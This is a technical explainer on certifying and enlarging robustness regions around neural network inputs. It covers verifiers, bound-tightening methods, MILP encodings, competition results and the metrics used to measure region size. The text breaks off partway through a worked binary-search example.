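# Computing and enlarging certified robustness regions around inputs of neural networks

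## What a certified region is and how a verifier proves one

A certified robustness region is a set of inputs around a given input on which a neural network's prediction has been proved to stay the same. It can be a cube, a box with unequal sides, a ball or a less regular shape. Larger regions are generally more useful because they cover more of the inputs the network may receive in use, and a good part of the research on neural network verification goes into finding provable regions that are as large as possible.

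The networks considered here are classifiers, which take a list of numbers, such as the brightness of every pixel in an image, and compute a score for each class. They predict the class with the highest score. Layers of neurons lie between the input and the scores. Each neuron computes a weighted sum of the values in the previous layer, adds a constant and passes the result through an activation function. A very common activation function is the rectified linear unit, ReLU(z) = max(z, 0), which keeps positive numbers and replaces negative ones with zero.

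Classifiers trained only for accuracy are vulnerable to adversarial examples, inputs that differ very little from an ordinary input but receive a different prediction. Attack programs search for such inputs, usually by following the gradient of the scores. A failed attack is only weak evidence of robustness. Tjeng, Xiao and Tedrake (2017), in *Evaluating Robustness of Neural Networks with Mixed Integer Programming*, point out that defences that looked successful when published have often fallen to a new class of attacks. A certificate covers every input in its region, so it holds against any attack that stays inside the region, including attacks not yet invented.

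### The margin

The margin at an input is the score of the predicted class minus the highest score of any other class. The prediction holds where the margin is positive, and two classes tie where it is zero. Proving that the prediction is the same everywhere in a region therefore means proving that the margin is positive everywhere in it. *SoK* (Li, Xie and Li, 2020), a survey of certified robustness, writes this as a minimization problem, which is to find the smallest margin in the region and check that it is positive. A verifier, a program that takes a network and a region and attempts the proof, can succeed by finding any positive lower bound on that minimum, without computing the minimum itself.

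A certified region guarantees that the network's prediction is the same throughout the region, but not that the prediction is correct. A network that misclassifies a photograph of a cat as a dog may have a large certified region around the photograph, and it makes the same mistake on every input in that region.

A verifier checks a proposed region but does not find one. *On Certifying Non-uniform Bounds against Adversarial Attacks* (Liu, Tomioka and Cevher, 2019) states the larger goal, which is to find the largest neighbourhood of an input on which the prediction stays the same. Methods for finding large regions either call a verifier repeatedly on different proposals or use its internal formulas. In both cases, the size of the resulting region depends on how tight the verifier's bounds are.

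### Sound, complete and incomplete

A sound verifier certifies a region only if the margin is positive throughout. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, by Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), describes one tool without this guarantee, SobolBox. It evaluates the network at many sample points, refines the most extreme ones by optimization and, if it finds no violation, reports that there is none. Its developer calls such verdicts "high-confidence but unsound", because the search may miss the worst input. These verdicts are evidence, possibly good evidence, that the margin is positive throughout the region, but they do not certify it.

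A verifier is complete if, given enough time, it always decides whether the region is robust. An incomplete verifier may answer "unknown", in which case the region may or may not contain a counterexample. Tjeng and colleagues trace the difference to the set of outputs that each kind of verifier reasons about. A complete verifier uses exactly the outputs that the region can produce, while an incomplete one uses a larger set that encloses them and is easier to describe. That larger set may include outputs with a negative margin that no input in the region produces. In practice everyone sets a time limit, and a complete verifier that reaches it also answers "unknown". Its remaining advantage is that it can decide more cases when given more time.

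### An example network

A network with two inputs and two hidden neurons is enough to show how verifiers differ. The inputs x1 and x2 both range over [−2, 2]. The hidden neurons compute

z1 = 2x1 + x2 and z2 = 2x1 − x2,

and pass them through a ReLU each. Class A has the constant score 3, and class B has the score ReLU(z1) + ReLU(z2). The margin of A over B is then

m = 3 − ReLU(2x1 + x2) − ReLU(2x1 − x2).

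The reference input is (0, 0). Both ReLUs give zero there, so the margin is 3 and the prediction is A. It remains A as long as the two ReLUs sum to less than 3, which happens exactly when x1 < 0.75 and 2x1 + |x2| < 3. Raising x1 to 0.75 always changes the prediction, and when |x2| is above 1.5 a smaller increase is enough. Lowering x1 from the reference input never changes it.

A box around (0, 0) with half-width a in the first input and b in the second contains every point with x1 in [−a, a] and x2 in [−b, b]. A verifier has to compute an upper bound on the sum of the two ReLUs over this box. If the bound is below 3, it certifies the box.

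### Interval bounds

The simplest verifier passes a lower and an upper value for each neuron from layer to layer. On the box, 2x1 lies between −2a and 2a, and x2 between −b and b. Adding the ends gives −(2a + b) ≤ z1 ≤ 2a + b. The range of z2 is the same, since subtracting x2 from 2x1 instead of adding it makes no difference when x2 ranges symmetrically around zero. After the ReLU, each neuron lies between 0 and 2a + b. The sum of the two is therefore at most

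(2a + b) + (2a + b) = 4a + 2b.

The ranges for z1 and z2 are as tight as possible. Tjeng and colleagues note that interval arithmetic is always optimal for the first layer, because the inputs vary independently. The last addition makes the bounds loose. With x1 = a, z1 is largest at x2 = b and z2 is largest at x2 = −b, and no single input has both values of x2. Interval arithmetic does not track the inputs the two neurons share, so it adds two worst cases that cannot occur together (and in deeper networks it does so again at every layer). But interval bounds are very fast to compute. For N layers of at most n neurons, Liu and colleagues give a complexity on the order of Nn² operations, about as many as evaluating the network a few times.

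### Linear relaxation

A better bound keeps track of the inputs by enclosing each activation function between straight lines. Suppose that the input z of a ReLU lies between l and u, with l < 0 < u. Such a ReLU is unstable: it may be on or off within the region. Its graph is a flat piece followed by a rising piece, and the lowest straight line that stays above it on the whole range joins the two endpoints, (l, 0) and (u, u). That line is

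ReLU(z) ≤ u/(u − l) · (z − l).

In the example l = −(2a + b) and u = 2a + b for both neurons. The slope u/(u − l) is then 1/2, and

ReLU(z1) ≤ ½(z1 + 2a + b),
ReLU(z2) ≤ ½(z2 + 2a + b).

The next step is to add the two lines *before* putting in any numbers for the inputs. The sum is ½(z1 + z2) + 2a + b. Since z1 + z2 = 4x1, with x2 cancelling, this equals 2x1 + 2a + b. Its largest value on the box, at x1 = a, is

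4a + b.

This is smaller than the interval bound by exactly b, which is what the cancellation of x2 saves.

*Efficient Neural Network Robustness Certification with General Activation Functions* (Zhang, Weng et al., 2018) introduced CROWN, which does the same for networks of any depth. CROWN works backwards from the output. At each layer it replaces every activation with its upper or lower line, depending on the sign of the weight in front of it, until only a linear function of the inputs is left. The maximum of a linear function over a box or a ball has a closed formula, so CROWN needs no optimization solver. *An Abstract Domain for Certifying Neural Networks* (Singh, Gehr et al., 2019) introduced DeepPoly, a system based on the theory of program analysis. Its construction is closely related to CROWN's and combines polyhedra and intervals to describe the possible values of the neurons.

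The lower line can be any line through the origin with a slope between 0 and 1, since all of these stay below the ReLU. Zhang and colleagues use slope 1 when u is at least as large as |l| and slope 0 otherwise, which minimizes the area between the line and the function. Compared with Fast-Lin, an earlier method that gives the lower line the same slope as the upper one, this choice raised the perturbation size they could certify by up to 26 percent. It makes no difference in the example, because both ReLUs enter the margin with a minus sign and only their upper lines matter. For m layers of n neurons, the method takes on the order of m²n³ operations, which is well above what intervals need but still polynomial. Zhang and colleagues report about a minute on one processor core for a network with more than 10,000 neurons.

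Intervals sometimes give a tighter bound than linear relaxation, as they do for the smallest possible sum of the two ReLUs in the example network. Intervals give 0, which is correct. Parallel lines of slope 1/2 give ½(z1 + z2) = 2x1, which can be as low as −2a, although a sum of ReLUs cannot be negative. Liu and colleagues explain that interval arithmetic applies the activation function exactly but loses precision by ignoring the links between neurons, whereas linear relaxation keeps those links but loses precision at each unstable activation. Their algorithm computes both bounds at every layer and keeps the better one.

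### Exact analysis

The example is small enough to solve completely. A ReLU returns either its input or zero, whichever is larger, so the sum of the two ReLUs is always the largest of four expressions: 0, z1, z2 and z1 + z2. On the box, z1 and z2 each reach 2a + b at most, and z1 + z2 = 4x1 reaches 4a. The exact worst case is

max(4a, 2a + b).

The input at the corner (a, b) of the box attains this value, so no sound verifier can prove a tighter bound. Linear relaxation overshoots it by the smaller of b and 2a.

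| Half-widths | Interval bound | Linear relaxation | Exact |
|---|---|---|---|
| a = 0.4, b = 0.4 | 2.4 | 2.0 | 1.6 |
| a = 0.55, b = 0.55 | 3.3 | 2.75 | 2.2 |
| a = 0.7, b = 0.7 | 4.2 | 3.5 | 2.8 |
| a = 0.8, b = 0.8 | 4.8 | 4.0 | 3.2 |
| a = 0.25, b = 1.5 | 4.0 | 2.5 | 2.0 |
| a = 0.7, b = 0.05 | 2.9 | 2.85 | 2.8 |

A verifier certifies a box when its entry is below 3. All three certify the square with half-width 0.4. At 0.55 interval bounds fail, and at 0.7 linear relaxation fails too, although the square still contains no counterexamples. At 0.8 the square is not robust, because the input (0.8, 0) has margin 3 − 3.2 = −0.2. An incomplete verifier returns "unknown" for both the safe square at 0.7 and the unsafe one at 0.8. The last two rows show how much the precision of the bounds depends on the box's shape. In the tall, narrow box the interval bound is twice the exact value, and in the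 flat one the three methods nearly agree, because x2, which causes all the imprecision, hardly varies.

(All of this is arithmetic with real numbers. Computers round, and George, Cruden and colleagues (2026), in *TorchLean*, warn that rounding can invalidate a guarantee that holds on paper.)

### Why exact verification is hard

Two unstable ReLUs gave four cases. With n of them there can be 2ⁿ, and no known method avoids this growth in general. Deciding whether the region contains a counterexample is NP-complete, which makes it one of a large family of problems whose solutions are quick to check once found, but with no known algorithm that is fast in every case. The literature applies the term to verification as a whole. Bosman, Liu and colleagues (2026) stress in *Exploring Solver-Level Warmstarting for Neural Network Verification* that verification is NP-complete even for common robustness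 properties, so considering only small regions around an input does not help with the worst case.

The usual proof of such hardness encodes a known hard problem in a network. In the 3-SAT problem, the task is to find true-or-false values that satisfy every clause in a list, where each clause joins three variables or their negations by "or". Edoardo Manino's SAT ReLU benchmark, which Ladner and colleagues describe, turns such formulas into networks with a single hidden layer. The following construction has the same size, with 1 for true and 0 for false. For the clause "p or not q or r", the neuron ReLU(1 − p − (1 − q) − r) gives 1 if the clause is false and 0 if it is true. Inputs can also take values between 0 and 1, which have no logical meaning, so each variable p gets a penalty ReLU(p) − ReLU(2p − 1), which is zero at 0 and 1 and positive in between. A formula with c clauses and v variables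 therefore needs c + 2v hidden neurons.

The margin is the sum of all the clause neurons plus K times the sum of the penalties, minus ½, where K is the largest number of clauses that any one variable appears in. At a satisfying assignment the margin is −½. If there is no satisfying assignment, the margin is at least ½ on the whole cube of inputs from 0 to 1, because rounding every input to the nearer of 0 and 1 raises the clause terms by no more than it removes in penalties. A complete verifier that proves the margin positive on the cube therefore proves that the formula has no solution. If it could do so quickly for every network, it would solve every 3-SAT problem quickly. Manino built the benchmark to catch faulty verifiers, since the right answer for each formula is known in advance.

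Approximating the certified radius, which is the radius of the ball around the input that a verifier can certify, is also hard. Li and colleagues cite a result that, unless P = NP, no polynomial-time verifier can guarantee even a fixed fraction of the radius that a complete verifier would certify.

These statements are about the worst case, and trained networks are often much easier to verify than networks built to encode logic puzzles. The main reason is that many ReLUs are stable on a small region. If u ≤ 0 the neuron always outputs zero, and if l ≥ 0 it always passes its input through, so neither adds a case. In the example, both neurons are unstable on every box, however small, because z1 and z2 are zero at the reference input, but this is not typical of networks of practical size. Tjeng and colleagues verified networks with over 100,000 ReLUs. For one classifier of handwritten digits,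 they settled every test image under changes of up to 0.1 per pixel (on a scale from 0 to 1). They found adversarial examples for 4.38 percent of the images and certified the rest.

### Encoding a ReLU with a binary variable

Their tool was a mixed-integer linear program, or MILP: an optimization problem with linear constraints in which some of the variables must be whole numbers. The weighted sums in a network are linear already. Only the ReLUs need work, and each unstable one takes a single extra variable δ, which is 0 or 1. If z lies between l and u, then y = ReLU(z) holds exactly when

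y ≥ 0, y ≥ z, y ≤ u·δ, y ≤ z − l·(1 − δ), with δ either 0 or 1.

When δ = 1, the last constraint becomes y ≤ z. Together with y ≥ z, this forces y = z, and y ≥ 0 then requires z ≥ 0, so the ReLU is on. When δ = 0, the third constraint becomes y ≤ 0, which forces y = 0 and z ≤ 0, so the ReLU is off. For the example network, the MILP maximizes y1 + y2 over the box with two δ variables, whose four settings are the cases of the exact analysis.

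If δ may take any value between 0 and 1, the problem becomes a linear program, which solvers handle quickly. Eliminating δ from the two upper constraints gives y ≤ u/(u − l) · (z − l), the upper line of the linear relaxation, so the incomplete method is the complete method with its binary variables allowed to take fractional values.

So l and u should also be as tight as possible. On the square with half-width 0.7, they are −2.1 and 2.1, and the loosened program gives a bound of 3.5. If they were computed for the full input range [−2, 2], they would be −6 and 6, and the program's bound would rise to 7.4. On a digit classifier, Tjeng and colleagues found that computing l and u for all valid images instead of for the region in question increased the mean time to solve the main program from 0.08 seconds to more than 56 seconds.

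### Branch and bound

Complete verifiers rarely go through all the cases. Branch and bound starts with a quickly computed bound for the whole region. If that bound fails, it splits the problem in two, usually by fixing one unstable ReLU as on in one branch and off in the other. It bounds each branch separately, closes those whose bound suffices, and splits the others again, until all branches are closed or it finds a real counterexample. On the square with half-width 0.7, the linear bound of 3.5 is too high, so the verifier splits on the first ReLU. With it off, only the second can contribute, at most 2.1, and the branch closes. With it on, the bound is still 3.5, so this branch needs a second split: with both ReLUs on, the sum is 4x1 ≤ 2.8, and with only the first on, it is at most 2.1. The bounds of all three branches are now below 3, so the square is certified. The square with half-width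 0.55 would have needed no split. Bosman and colleagues observe the same tendency at full scale, where running times tend to become prohibitive as the region approaches the decision boundary, which is where a search for the largest certifiable region has to work.

### The leading complete verifiers

The verification competition VNN-COMP, which researchers have held every year since 2020, is the best guide to which complete verifiers are strongest. The organizers run all tools on hardware of equal cost. A tool earns 10 points for each correct proof or counterexample and loses 150 for a wrong answer, and the organizers rescale the points so that every benchmark counts equally. Ladner and colleagues report these results for the 2026 regular track, which had 3,373 instances, not all of them about robustness:

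| Tool | Score | Properties proved | Counterexamples found |
|---|---|---|---|
| α,β-CROWN | 2344.0 | 1,982 | 1,182 |
| Vibecheck | 2278.6 | 1,947 | 1,161 |
| PyRAT | 1813.6 | 1,586 | 1,093 |
| NeuralSAT | 1725.5 | 1,639 | 998 |
| SuperSimple (incomplete baseline) | 665.3 | 544 | 1,007 |

α,β-CROWN, from a team that the University of Illinois Urbana-Champaign leads, builds on the CROWN bounds above. It improves them by gradient ascent, feeds the constraints from each split back into them, runs on graphics processors and hands some smaller networks to a MILP solver. It also won in 2025, when Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025), in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*, listed NeuralSAT second and PyRAT third. Vibecheck is new. Doug Wehbe and Stanley Bak of Stony Brook University made it in two months with the coding agent Claude Code, and it combines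 most of the techniques in this field, MILP and branch and bound among them. NeuralSAT's score includes penalties: the organizers counted 94 of its answers as wrong or as lacking a counterexample, against one for α,β-CROWN.

SuperSimple is in the table because it does no branching. Konstantin Kaulen wrote it as a minimal baseline that runs an attack, then CROWN, then CROWN with optimized lines, and then stops. It found 85 percent as many counterexamples as the winner but only 27 percent as many proofs. Some of that gap is due to weaker hardware and to benchmarks on which it solved nothing, but the pattern is expected, because attacks work well and take little compute, while the extra machinery mainly helps with proofs.

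Even the winner, α,β-CROWN, sometimes runs out of time. Kaulen also ran it on 60,000 robustness problems from six image classifiers that he had trained specifically to be verifiable, with a limit of 1,000 seconds per problem. It left 2,994 of them undecided, including 14.33 percent of the problems on the hardest network.

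## Choosing the shape of the region and the measure of its size

Searching for a large region requires choosing which shapes to submit to the verifier and which measure of size to maximize. Both choices strongly affect the result. In the example network, the largest certifiable region around (0, 0) has an area of 1.77 if it must be a disc and 10 if it can be any upright rectangle.

### Shapes

The simplest region is a ball, which contains all inputs within distance r of the reference input. Its shape depends on the norm, the rule for measuring distance. The ℓ∞ norm measures the largest change in any single feature, and its balls are cubes. The ℓ2 norm is ordinary Euclidean distance, and its balls are round. The ℓ1 norm adds up the changes in all features, and its balls are cross-polytopes, which look like diamonds in two dimensions. The single number r describes each of these uniform regions.

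Giving every feature its own scale turns the cube into a non-uniform box and the round ball into an ellipsoid. A symmetric box extends by the same half-width εᵢ on both sides of the reference input in feature i. An asymmetric box has a separate lower limit lᵢ and upper limit uᵢ for each feature, or 2n numbers for n features. Liu and colleagues suggest, as future work, rotating the box to follow correlations between features. For an image of 784 pixels, the rotation alone has 306,936 free parameters. A polytope can have any number of flat faces at any angle.

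The largest region of each shape for the example network is as follows. A region of exactly the size given touches the decision boundary, where the classes tie, so a certified region must be slightly smaller.

| Shape | Largest region around (0, 0) | Area |
|---|---|---|
| Disc | radius 0.75 | 1.77 |
| Square | half-width 0.75 | 2.25 |
| Symmetric box | half-widths 0.75 and 1.5 | 4.5 |
| Upright ellipse | semi-axes 0.75 and 2 | 4.71 |
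| Asymmetric box | x1 in [−2, 0.5], x2 in [−2, 2] | 10 |
| Polytope | corners (−2, ±2), (0.5, ±2), (0.75, ±1.5) | 10.88 |

The disc and the square cannot grow past the line x1 = 0.75, although x2 could still vary by twice as much. Lowering x1 never changes the prediction, but only the last two shapes benefit from this. The polytope covers every input that the network assigns to class A.

With linear relaxation, checking a proposed region takes about the same amount of computation for most of these shapes. The final linear function, with weights wᵢ, can rise above its value at the reference input by at most Σ|wᵢ|εᵢ on a box with half-widths εᵢ, and by at most √(Σwᵢ²sᵢ²) on an ellipsoid with semi-axes sᵢ. Either formula takes about n operations, whether or not the widths are equal. Searching for a region with unequal widths takes more computation, because the search has to set n or 2n numbers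 instead of one. A general polytope has no such formula, and finding the maximum means solving a linear program. MILP verifiers accept boxes and polytopes directly, since their sides are linear constraints, but a curved surface needs quadratic ones. Liu and colleagues note that existing bounds implicitly favour the ℓ∞ norm, because they limit each hidden neuron separately, and that these bounds can be loose for other norms.

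The application sometimes determines the region's shape. In *Adversarial Robustness with Non-uniform Perturbations*, Erdemir, Bickford and colleagues (2021) argue that uniform regions are unrealistic for data such as malware features or credit applications. A malicious phone app may need permission to read the phone's location, so an attacker cannot change that feature, and a credit applicant's number of dependents is correlated with age. They use regions of the form ‖Ωδ‖ ≤ ε, where δ is the change to the input and Ω is a matrix. A diagonal Ω gives feature i the limit ε/Ωᵢᵢ. A full matrix computed from the correlations in the data gives a tilted ellipsoid, in which correlated features change together. Ω fixes the shape in advance, so only the scale ε remains to be found.

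A region can also be a range of image transformations, such as all rotations up to 10 degrees or all increases in brightness up to a limit. It has only one dimension per transformation, however many pixels the image has. Brightening all 784 pixels of an image together traces a line segment in pixel space, but the smallest box around that segment has 2⁷⁸⁴ corners, only two of which lie on the segment. Kabaha and Drachsler-Cohen (2022), in *Boosting Robustness Verification of Semantic Feature Neighborhoods*, note that such boxes lead to too many false alarms. Verifiers therefore encode the transformation itself, for example as an extra first layer of the network, and split its range into short pieces. Kabaha and Drachsler-Cohen's system VeeP chooses the length of each piece based on its successes and failures so far. With a limit of 90 minutes, it verified at least 96 percent of the largest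 certifiable range on average, compared with 73 percent for pieces of equal length. It took an average of 29 minutes per image.

All these regions start from a reference input. Geng, Wang and colleagues (2024) consider such local neighbourhoods too restrictive for verifying unseen test inputs, so in *Learning Minimal Neural Specifications* they define regions by the network's internal activations. In the example network, both ReLUs are off exactly when 2x1 + |x2| ≤ 0, and the margin is 3 for all such inputs. A region defined this way can be large, but it gives little information about how much a particular input can change before the prediction does.

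### Radius and volume

The usual measure of a uniform region's size is its radius r. Two radii are comparable only if they use the same norm and the same input scale. In 784 dimensions, the corners of a cube of half-width 0.1 are at a Euclidean distance of 0.1 × √784 = 2.8 from its centre. Liu and colleagues scale pixels to [−1, 1], so their half-width of 0.1 equals 0.05 on the [0, 1] scale that many others use.

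Non-uniform regions have no single radius, and the obvious substitute is volume. For a box it is the product of the widths,

V = ∏(uᵢ − lᵢ), or 2ⁿ∏εᵢ if the box is symmetric.

Volume is very hard to interpret in many dimensions. Narrowing all 784 widths by 10 percent multiplies the volume by 0.9⁷⁸⁴, or about 10⁻³⁶, while widening them all by 1 percent multiplies it by about 2,400. So even if one method certifies a region with 10³⁶ times the volume of another's, the difference may be too small to notice in any single pixel.

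Comparing volumes is even less informative when the regions have different shapes. A disc fills 79 percent of the square around it, but a 784-dimensional ball fills only about one part in 10⁸⁸⁹ of the cube around it. Yet the ball and the cube have the same radius, and both touch the nearest decision boundary if it is perpendicular to an axis.

Liu and colleagues maximize the logarithm of the volume, Σ log εᵢ (up to a constant). It ranks boxes in the same order and is easier to optimize. It also avoids a practical problem: with half-widths of 0.1 the product ∏εᵢ is 10⁻⁷⁸⁴, which ordinary floating-point arithmetic rounds to zero. For reporting they use the geometric mean,

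(∏εᵢ)^(1/n),

which is the half-width of the cube with the same volume. On one image of a handwritten digit, their uniform half-width was 0.0402 and the geometric mean of their non-uniform box was 0.0450. That is a gain of 12 percent per pixel, or a factor of about 10³⁸ in volume. The first figure gives a much better idea of what the method gained.

Eiras, Alfarra and colleagues (2021), in *ANCER*, carry the same idea over to ellipsoids and stretched cross-polytopes, which they certify for networks that vote over noisy copies of the input. An ellipsoid with semi-axes rσᵢ has the volume

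rⁿ · π^(n/2)/Γ(n/2 + 1) · ∏σᵢ,

where Γ is the gamma function, which extends the factorial to fractions. A cross-polytope that reaches rλᵢ along axis i has the volume (2r)ⁿ/n! · ∏λᵢ. Taking the nth root and dropping the constant leaves r(∏σᵢ)^(1/n) or r(∏λᵢ)^(1/n), which they call the proxy radius. Since the constants differ between shapes, proxy radii are comparable only within one shape.

They also propose a stricter criterion, under which one certificate is superior to another only if its region strictly contains the other's. An ellipsoid contains a ball if its shortest semi-axis is at least as long as the ball's radius. In the example network, the box with half-widths 0.75 and 1.5 is superior to the square with half-width 0.75. The box with half-widths 0.5 and 2 is not, although its area is 4 against 2.25, because it covers a smaller range of x1. The criterion leaves many such pairs unranked,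 and they can then be compared only by volume.

The choice between radius and volume can determine whether a method seems to help. For ℓ1 regions on ImageNet, Eiras and colleagues compare ANCER with a method that tunes a uniform region for each image. ANCER raised the average radius only from 0.729 to 0.730, but it raised the average proxy radius, which reflects volume, from 0.729 to 1.513. It therefore certified a much larger range of harmless changes while barely improving the guarantee in the worst direction.

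### Adding widths or multiplying them

Kabaha and Drachsler-Cohen (2023), in *Maximal Robust Neural Network Specifications via Oracle-guided Numerical Optimization*, present MaRVeL, a system for finding large asymmetric boxes, and measure its results by the average diameter,

(1/n) Σ(uᵢ − lᵢ).

This uses full widths where Liu and colleagues use half-widths, so a cube of half-width 0.1 scores 0.2 on one measure and 0.1 on the other. The more important difference is that it adds the widths instead of multiplying them, and this can change which box wins:

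| Half-widths in x1 and x2 | Area | Geometric mean half-width | Average diameter |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.75 and 0.75 | 2.25 | 0.75 | 1.5 |
| 0.75 and 1.5 | 4.5 | 1.06 | 2.25 |
| 0.5 and 2 | 4 | 1 | 2.5 |

The second box has the largest area and the third has the largest average diameter. Along the slanted part of the decision boundary, where 2a + b = 3, increasing the half-width a in x1 by one unit reduces the half-width b in x2 by two. Maximizing the sum a + b therefore narrows the box in x1 until b reaches the end of the input range at 2. If x2 could range over [−3, 3], this would give a = 0 and b = 3, a line segment with no area. Maximizing the sum of the logarithms would still give a = 0.75 and b = 1.5, because the gain from slightly widening a feature is inversely proportional to its width, and the logarithm falls without limit as the width approaches zero.

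Which behaviour is better depends on the features. *Provably Robust Adversarial Examples* (Dimitrov, Singh and colleagues, 2020) uses both measures in PARADE, a system that certifies regions consisting entirely of adversarial examples. For changes in pixel intensity, PARADE maximizes the sum of the widths, which a linear program can do. Although this leaves a few pixels with zero width, most keep a wide range. For geometric transformations, it maximizes the log-volume, which favours ranges of roughly equal size. These transformations have only three or four parameters, so a zero width would remove a whole transformation, such as rotation, from the certificate. If an attacker cannot change some features, as in Erdemir and colleagues' malware example, the product should include only the widths of the features that can change, since otherwise the volume is always zero.

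### Counting images

PARADE's results come as a number of concrete images. If pixels take 256 levels, from 0 to 255, and the limits lᵢ and uᵢ are on a scale from 0 to 1, the number of distinct images in a box is

∏(⌊255uᵢ⌋ − ⌈255lᵢ⌉ + 1),

where the brackets round down and up to whole levels. A pixel with zero width that stays at its original level contributes a factor of 1, so it does not wipe out the count as it does the volume. The count also exposes regions that are too small to matter. A cube with a half-width below 1/255 around an image has a positive volume but contains only the image itself. Dimitrov and colleagues count a region as a success only if it contains more than 1,000 images.

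Large image counts need the same caution as volumes because they depend on how many numbers make up each image. For the largest network tested on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small colour photographs, the median box contains about 10⁵⁷³ images. Each photograph consists of 3,072 numbers, so the geometric average is 10^(573/3072), or about 1.54, possible values per number. For one of the networks for handwritten digits, the median is smaller, at 10⁴⁹⁴ images, but it allows about 4.3 values per pixel because each image has only 784 pixels.

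For other shapes, the number of images is known only within bounds. Dimitrov and colleagues can extend a box to a polytope. On the same CIFAR-10 network, they bound the polytope's size by counting the images in a box inside it and a box around it, and the median counts are 10⁵⁷³ and 10⁶⁵⁴. For one combination of rotation, scaling and shearing, the bounds are 10⁵⁹⁹ and 10¹¹⁷³.

### Maximal and largest

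A box is maximal, in Kabaha and Drachsler-Cohen's definition, if extending any of its intervals would include an adversarial example. A maximal box is not necessarily the largest. In the example network, with the reference input at the origin, the decision boundary has a vertical stretch at x1 = 0.75 between heights −1.5 and 1.5. From each end of this stretch, the boundary slopes left until it meets the top or bottom of the input range at x1 = 0.5. A rectangle centred on the origin is maximal if its two right-hand corners lie on these sloping lines, because it can then grow neither wider nor taller. There are infinitely many such rectangles, with areas from 4 to 4.5.

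MaRVeL's results also show that a maximal box may not be the largest one. For a small network with two inputs, MaRVeL returned the maximal box [0.065, 0.878] × [0.649, 1], but a grid search over the whole decision boundary found a different box with an average diameter 7 percent larger. Such a search is impractical with more than a few features, so for images a maximal box is the best that can be expected.

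Whether a region is maximal also depends on which extensions are allowed. The square with half-width 0.75 is maximal among squares, but as a box it can still grow to a half-width of 1.5 in x2. If the box may also become asymmetric, it can then grow to the left and reach an area of 8.25. It cannot grow further, although the largest asymmetric box has an area of 10. Extending the best region of a simple family therefore may not produce the best region of a richer one. An incomplete verifier may also fail to certify any extension even when the region is still far from the decision boundary.

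### Averages over a test set

Papers usually compare methods by an average over many test inputs, which can mislead even when the measure for each input is sound. For example, if a classifier always predicts the same class, its certified region is the whole input space, so the region has the maximum size for every input it classifies correctly.

Sun, Mao and colleagues (2024), in *Average Certified Radius is a Poor Metric for Randomized Smoothing*, develop this into a criticism of the average certified radius, the most common summary figure for randomized smoothing. Randomized smoothing classifies an input by majority vote over noisy copies of it. If a share p of the copies receives the winning class, the certified radius is σΦ⁻¹(p), where σ is the standard deviation of the noise and Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the normal distribution function. The average certified radius is the mean of these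 radii over the test set, counting misclassified inputs as zero. In practice, the certificate uses a cautious lower estimate of p from a finite number N of noisy copies.

Their toy case has two equally common classes and σ = 1. One classifier always predicts the same class, so p is 1 on half the inputs and 0 on the rest. The other has p = 0.9 on every input. With N = 50 copies, the constant classifier has the higher average radius, 0.565 against 0.544. With 100 it is behind, at 0.750 against 0.756, and with 200 it leads again, at 0.913 against 0.909. It leads for all larger N, because its average grows without limit while the other classifier's can never exceed Φ⁻¹(0.9), about 1.28. These changes of order matter less when all papers use the same N, and the standard setting is 100,000. But the constant classifier's lead is large at that setting, because the maximum radius is about 3.8 and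 its average is half of that, about 1.9.

Under this formula, progress on easy inputs also raises the average far more than progress on hard ones. Raising p from 0.99 to 0.999 on one input adds as much to the average as raising it from 0 to 0.76 on another. Sun and colleagues found this bias in earlier training methods. On CIFAR-10 with σ = 0.5, ordinary training with noise gave an average of 0.562 and classified 68.7 percent of the test images correctly. The best earlier method, CAT-RS, raised the average to 0.757 but lowered the accuracy to 62.3 percent. They then built a method that discards hard training images and concentrates on the easy ones. It reached 0.760, the highest average in the comparison, with an accuracy of 59.3 percent. Of the 13 papers they surveyed from leading conferences, seven claimed the best results based on this average alone.

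The average certified radius is the area under the curve that shows, for each radius, the share of inputs classified correctly and certified at that radius. It does not show where two such curves cross. At a radius of 1.5, CAT-RS certifies 27.1 percent of the images and ordinary noise training only 9.4 percent, so anyone who needs large radii has good reason to prefer CAT-RS. Sun and colleagues accept that the field has made real progress at large radii. They recommend reporting the best certified accuracy at each radius, or the whole distribution of p when N varies. One model is then better than another if, for every threshold from 0.5 to 1, its p reaches the threshold on more inputs. Like the superset criterion for single regions, this criterion leaves some pairs of models unranked.

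## Finding the largest uniform region by searching over the radius

A uniform region around a reference input is determined by its radius. The upper limit on this radius is the distance to the nearest input that receives a different prediction, called the critical radius, robustness radius or minimum adversarial distortion. Every smaller ball is robust, and every larger one contains a counterexample. The standard way to approximate the critical radius is binary search, which calls a verifier at different radii and halves the range of candidates with each answer.

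### Why halving works

Robustness is monotone in the radius. The ball of radius 0.3 around an input contains the ball of radius 0.2, so a proof for 0.3 also covers 0.2, and a counterexample at a distance of 0.2 also rules out 0.3. As the radius grows, the correct answer changes only once, from "robust" to "not robust". Each verifier call therefore also settles either all smaller radii or all larger ones.

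The same argument works for two parameters at once. Elboher, Elsaleh and colleagues (2024), in *Robustness Assessment of a Runway Object Classifier for Safe Aircraft Taxiing*, tested an Airbus prototype that recognizes aircraft, vehicles and people on a runway. They allowed a brightness shift of up to β for the whole image together with noise of up to ε in each pixel, and sought to determine whether the network was robust for each of 30 combinations of β and ε. Their search starts with the most noise and the smallest shift. It lowers the noise after a counterexample, since larger shifts would also fail at that noise level, and raises the shift after a proof, since less noise would also pass at that shift. The search therefore follows the border between the robust combinations and the others, which takes on the order of m verifier calls on an m-by-m grid instead of m². For the 1,097 images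 whose analysis finished in time, the search needed no verifier call for 59 percent of the answers.

### Bisection

For a single radius, the procedure is bisection, or binary search:

1. Set *low* to 0. Run an attack and set *high* to the distance of the adversarial example it finds.
2. If *high* − *low* is at most the chosen precision δ, stop and report *low* as the certified radius.
3. Otherwise, call the verifier on the ball with radius (*low* + *high*)/2.
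4. If it returns a proof, raise *low* to that radius. If it returns a counterexample, lower *high* to the counterexample's distance, which may be smaller than the radius tested. Go back to step 2.

If an incomplete verifier returns "unknown", the search lowers *high* to the radius tested. Uniform shrinking, which moves the sides of a given box inward until the verifier can certify it, can use the same binary search.

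In the example network, suppose that an attack finds the input (0.9, 0.3), where the margin is 3 − 2.1 − 1.5 = −0.6. Its ℓ∞ distance from (0, 0) is 0.9, so the search starts with the range from 0 to 0.9. The first five calls go as follows, if every counterexample lies on the edge of the square tested:

| Call | Interval bounds | Linear relaxation | Exact |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.450: proof | 0.450: proof | 0.450: proof |
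| 2 | 0.675: unknown | 0.675: unknown | 0.675: proof |
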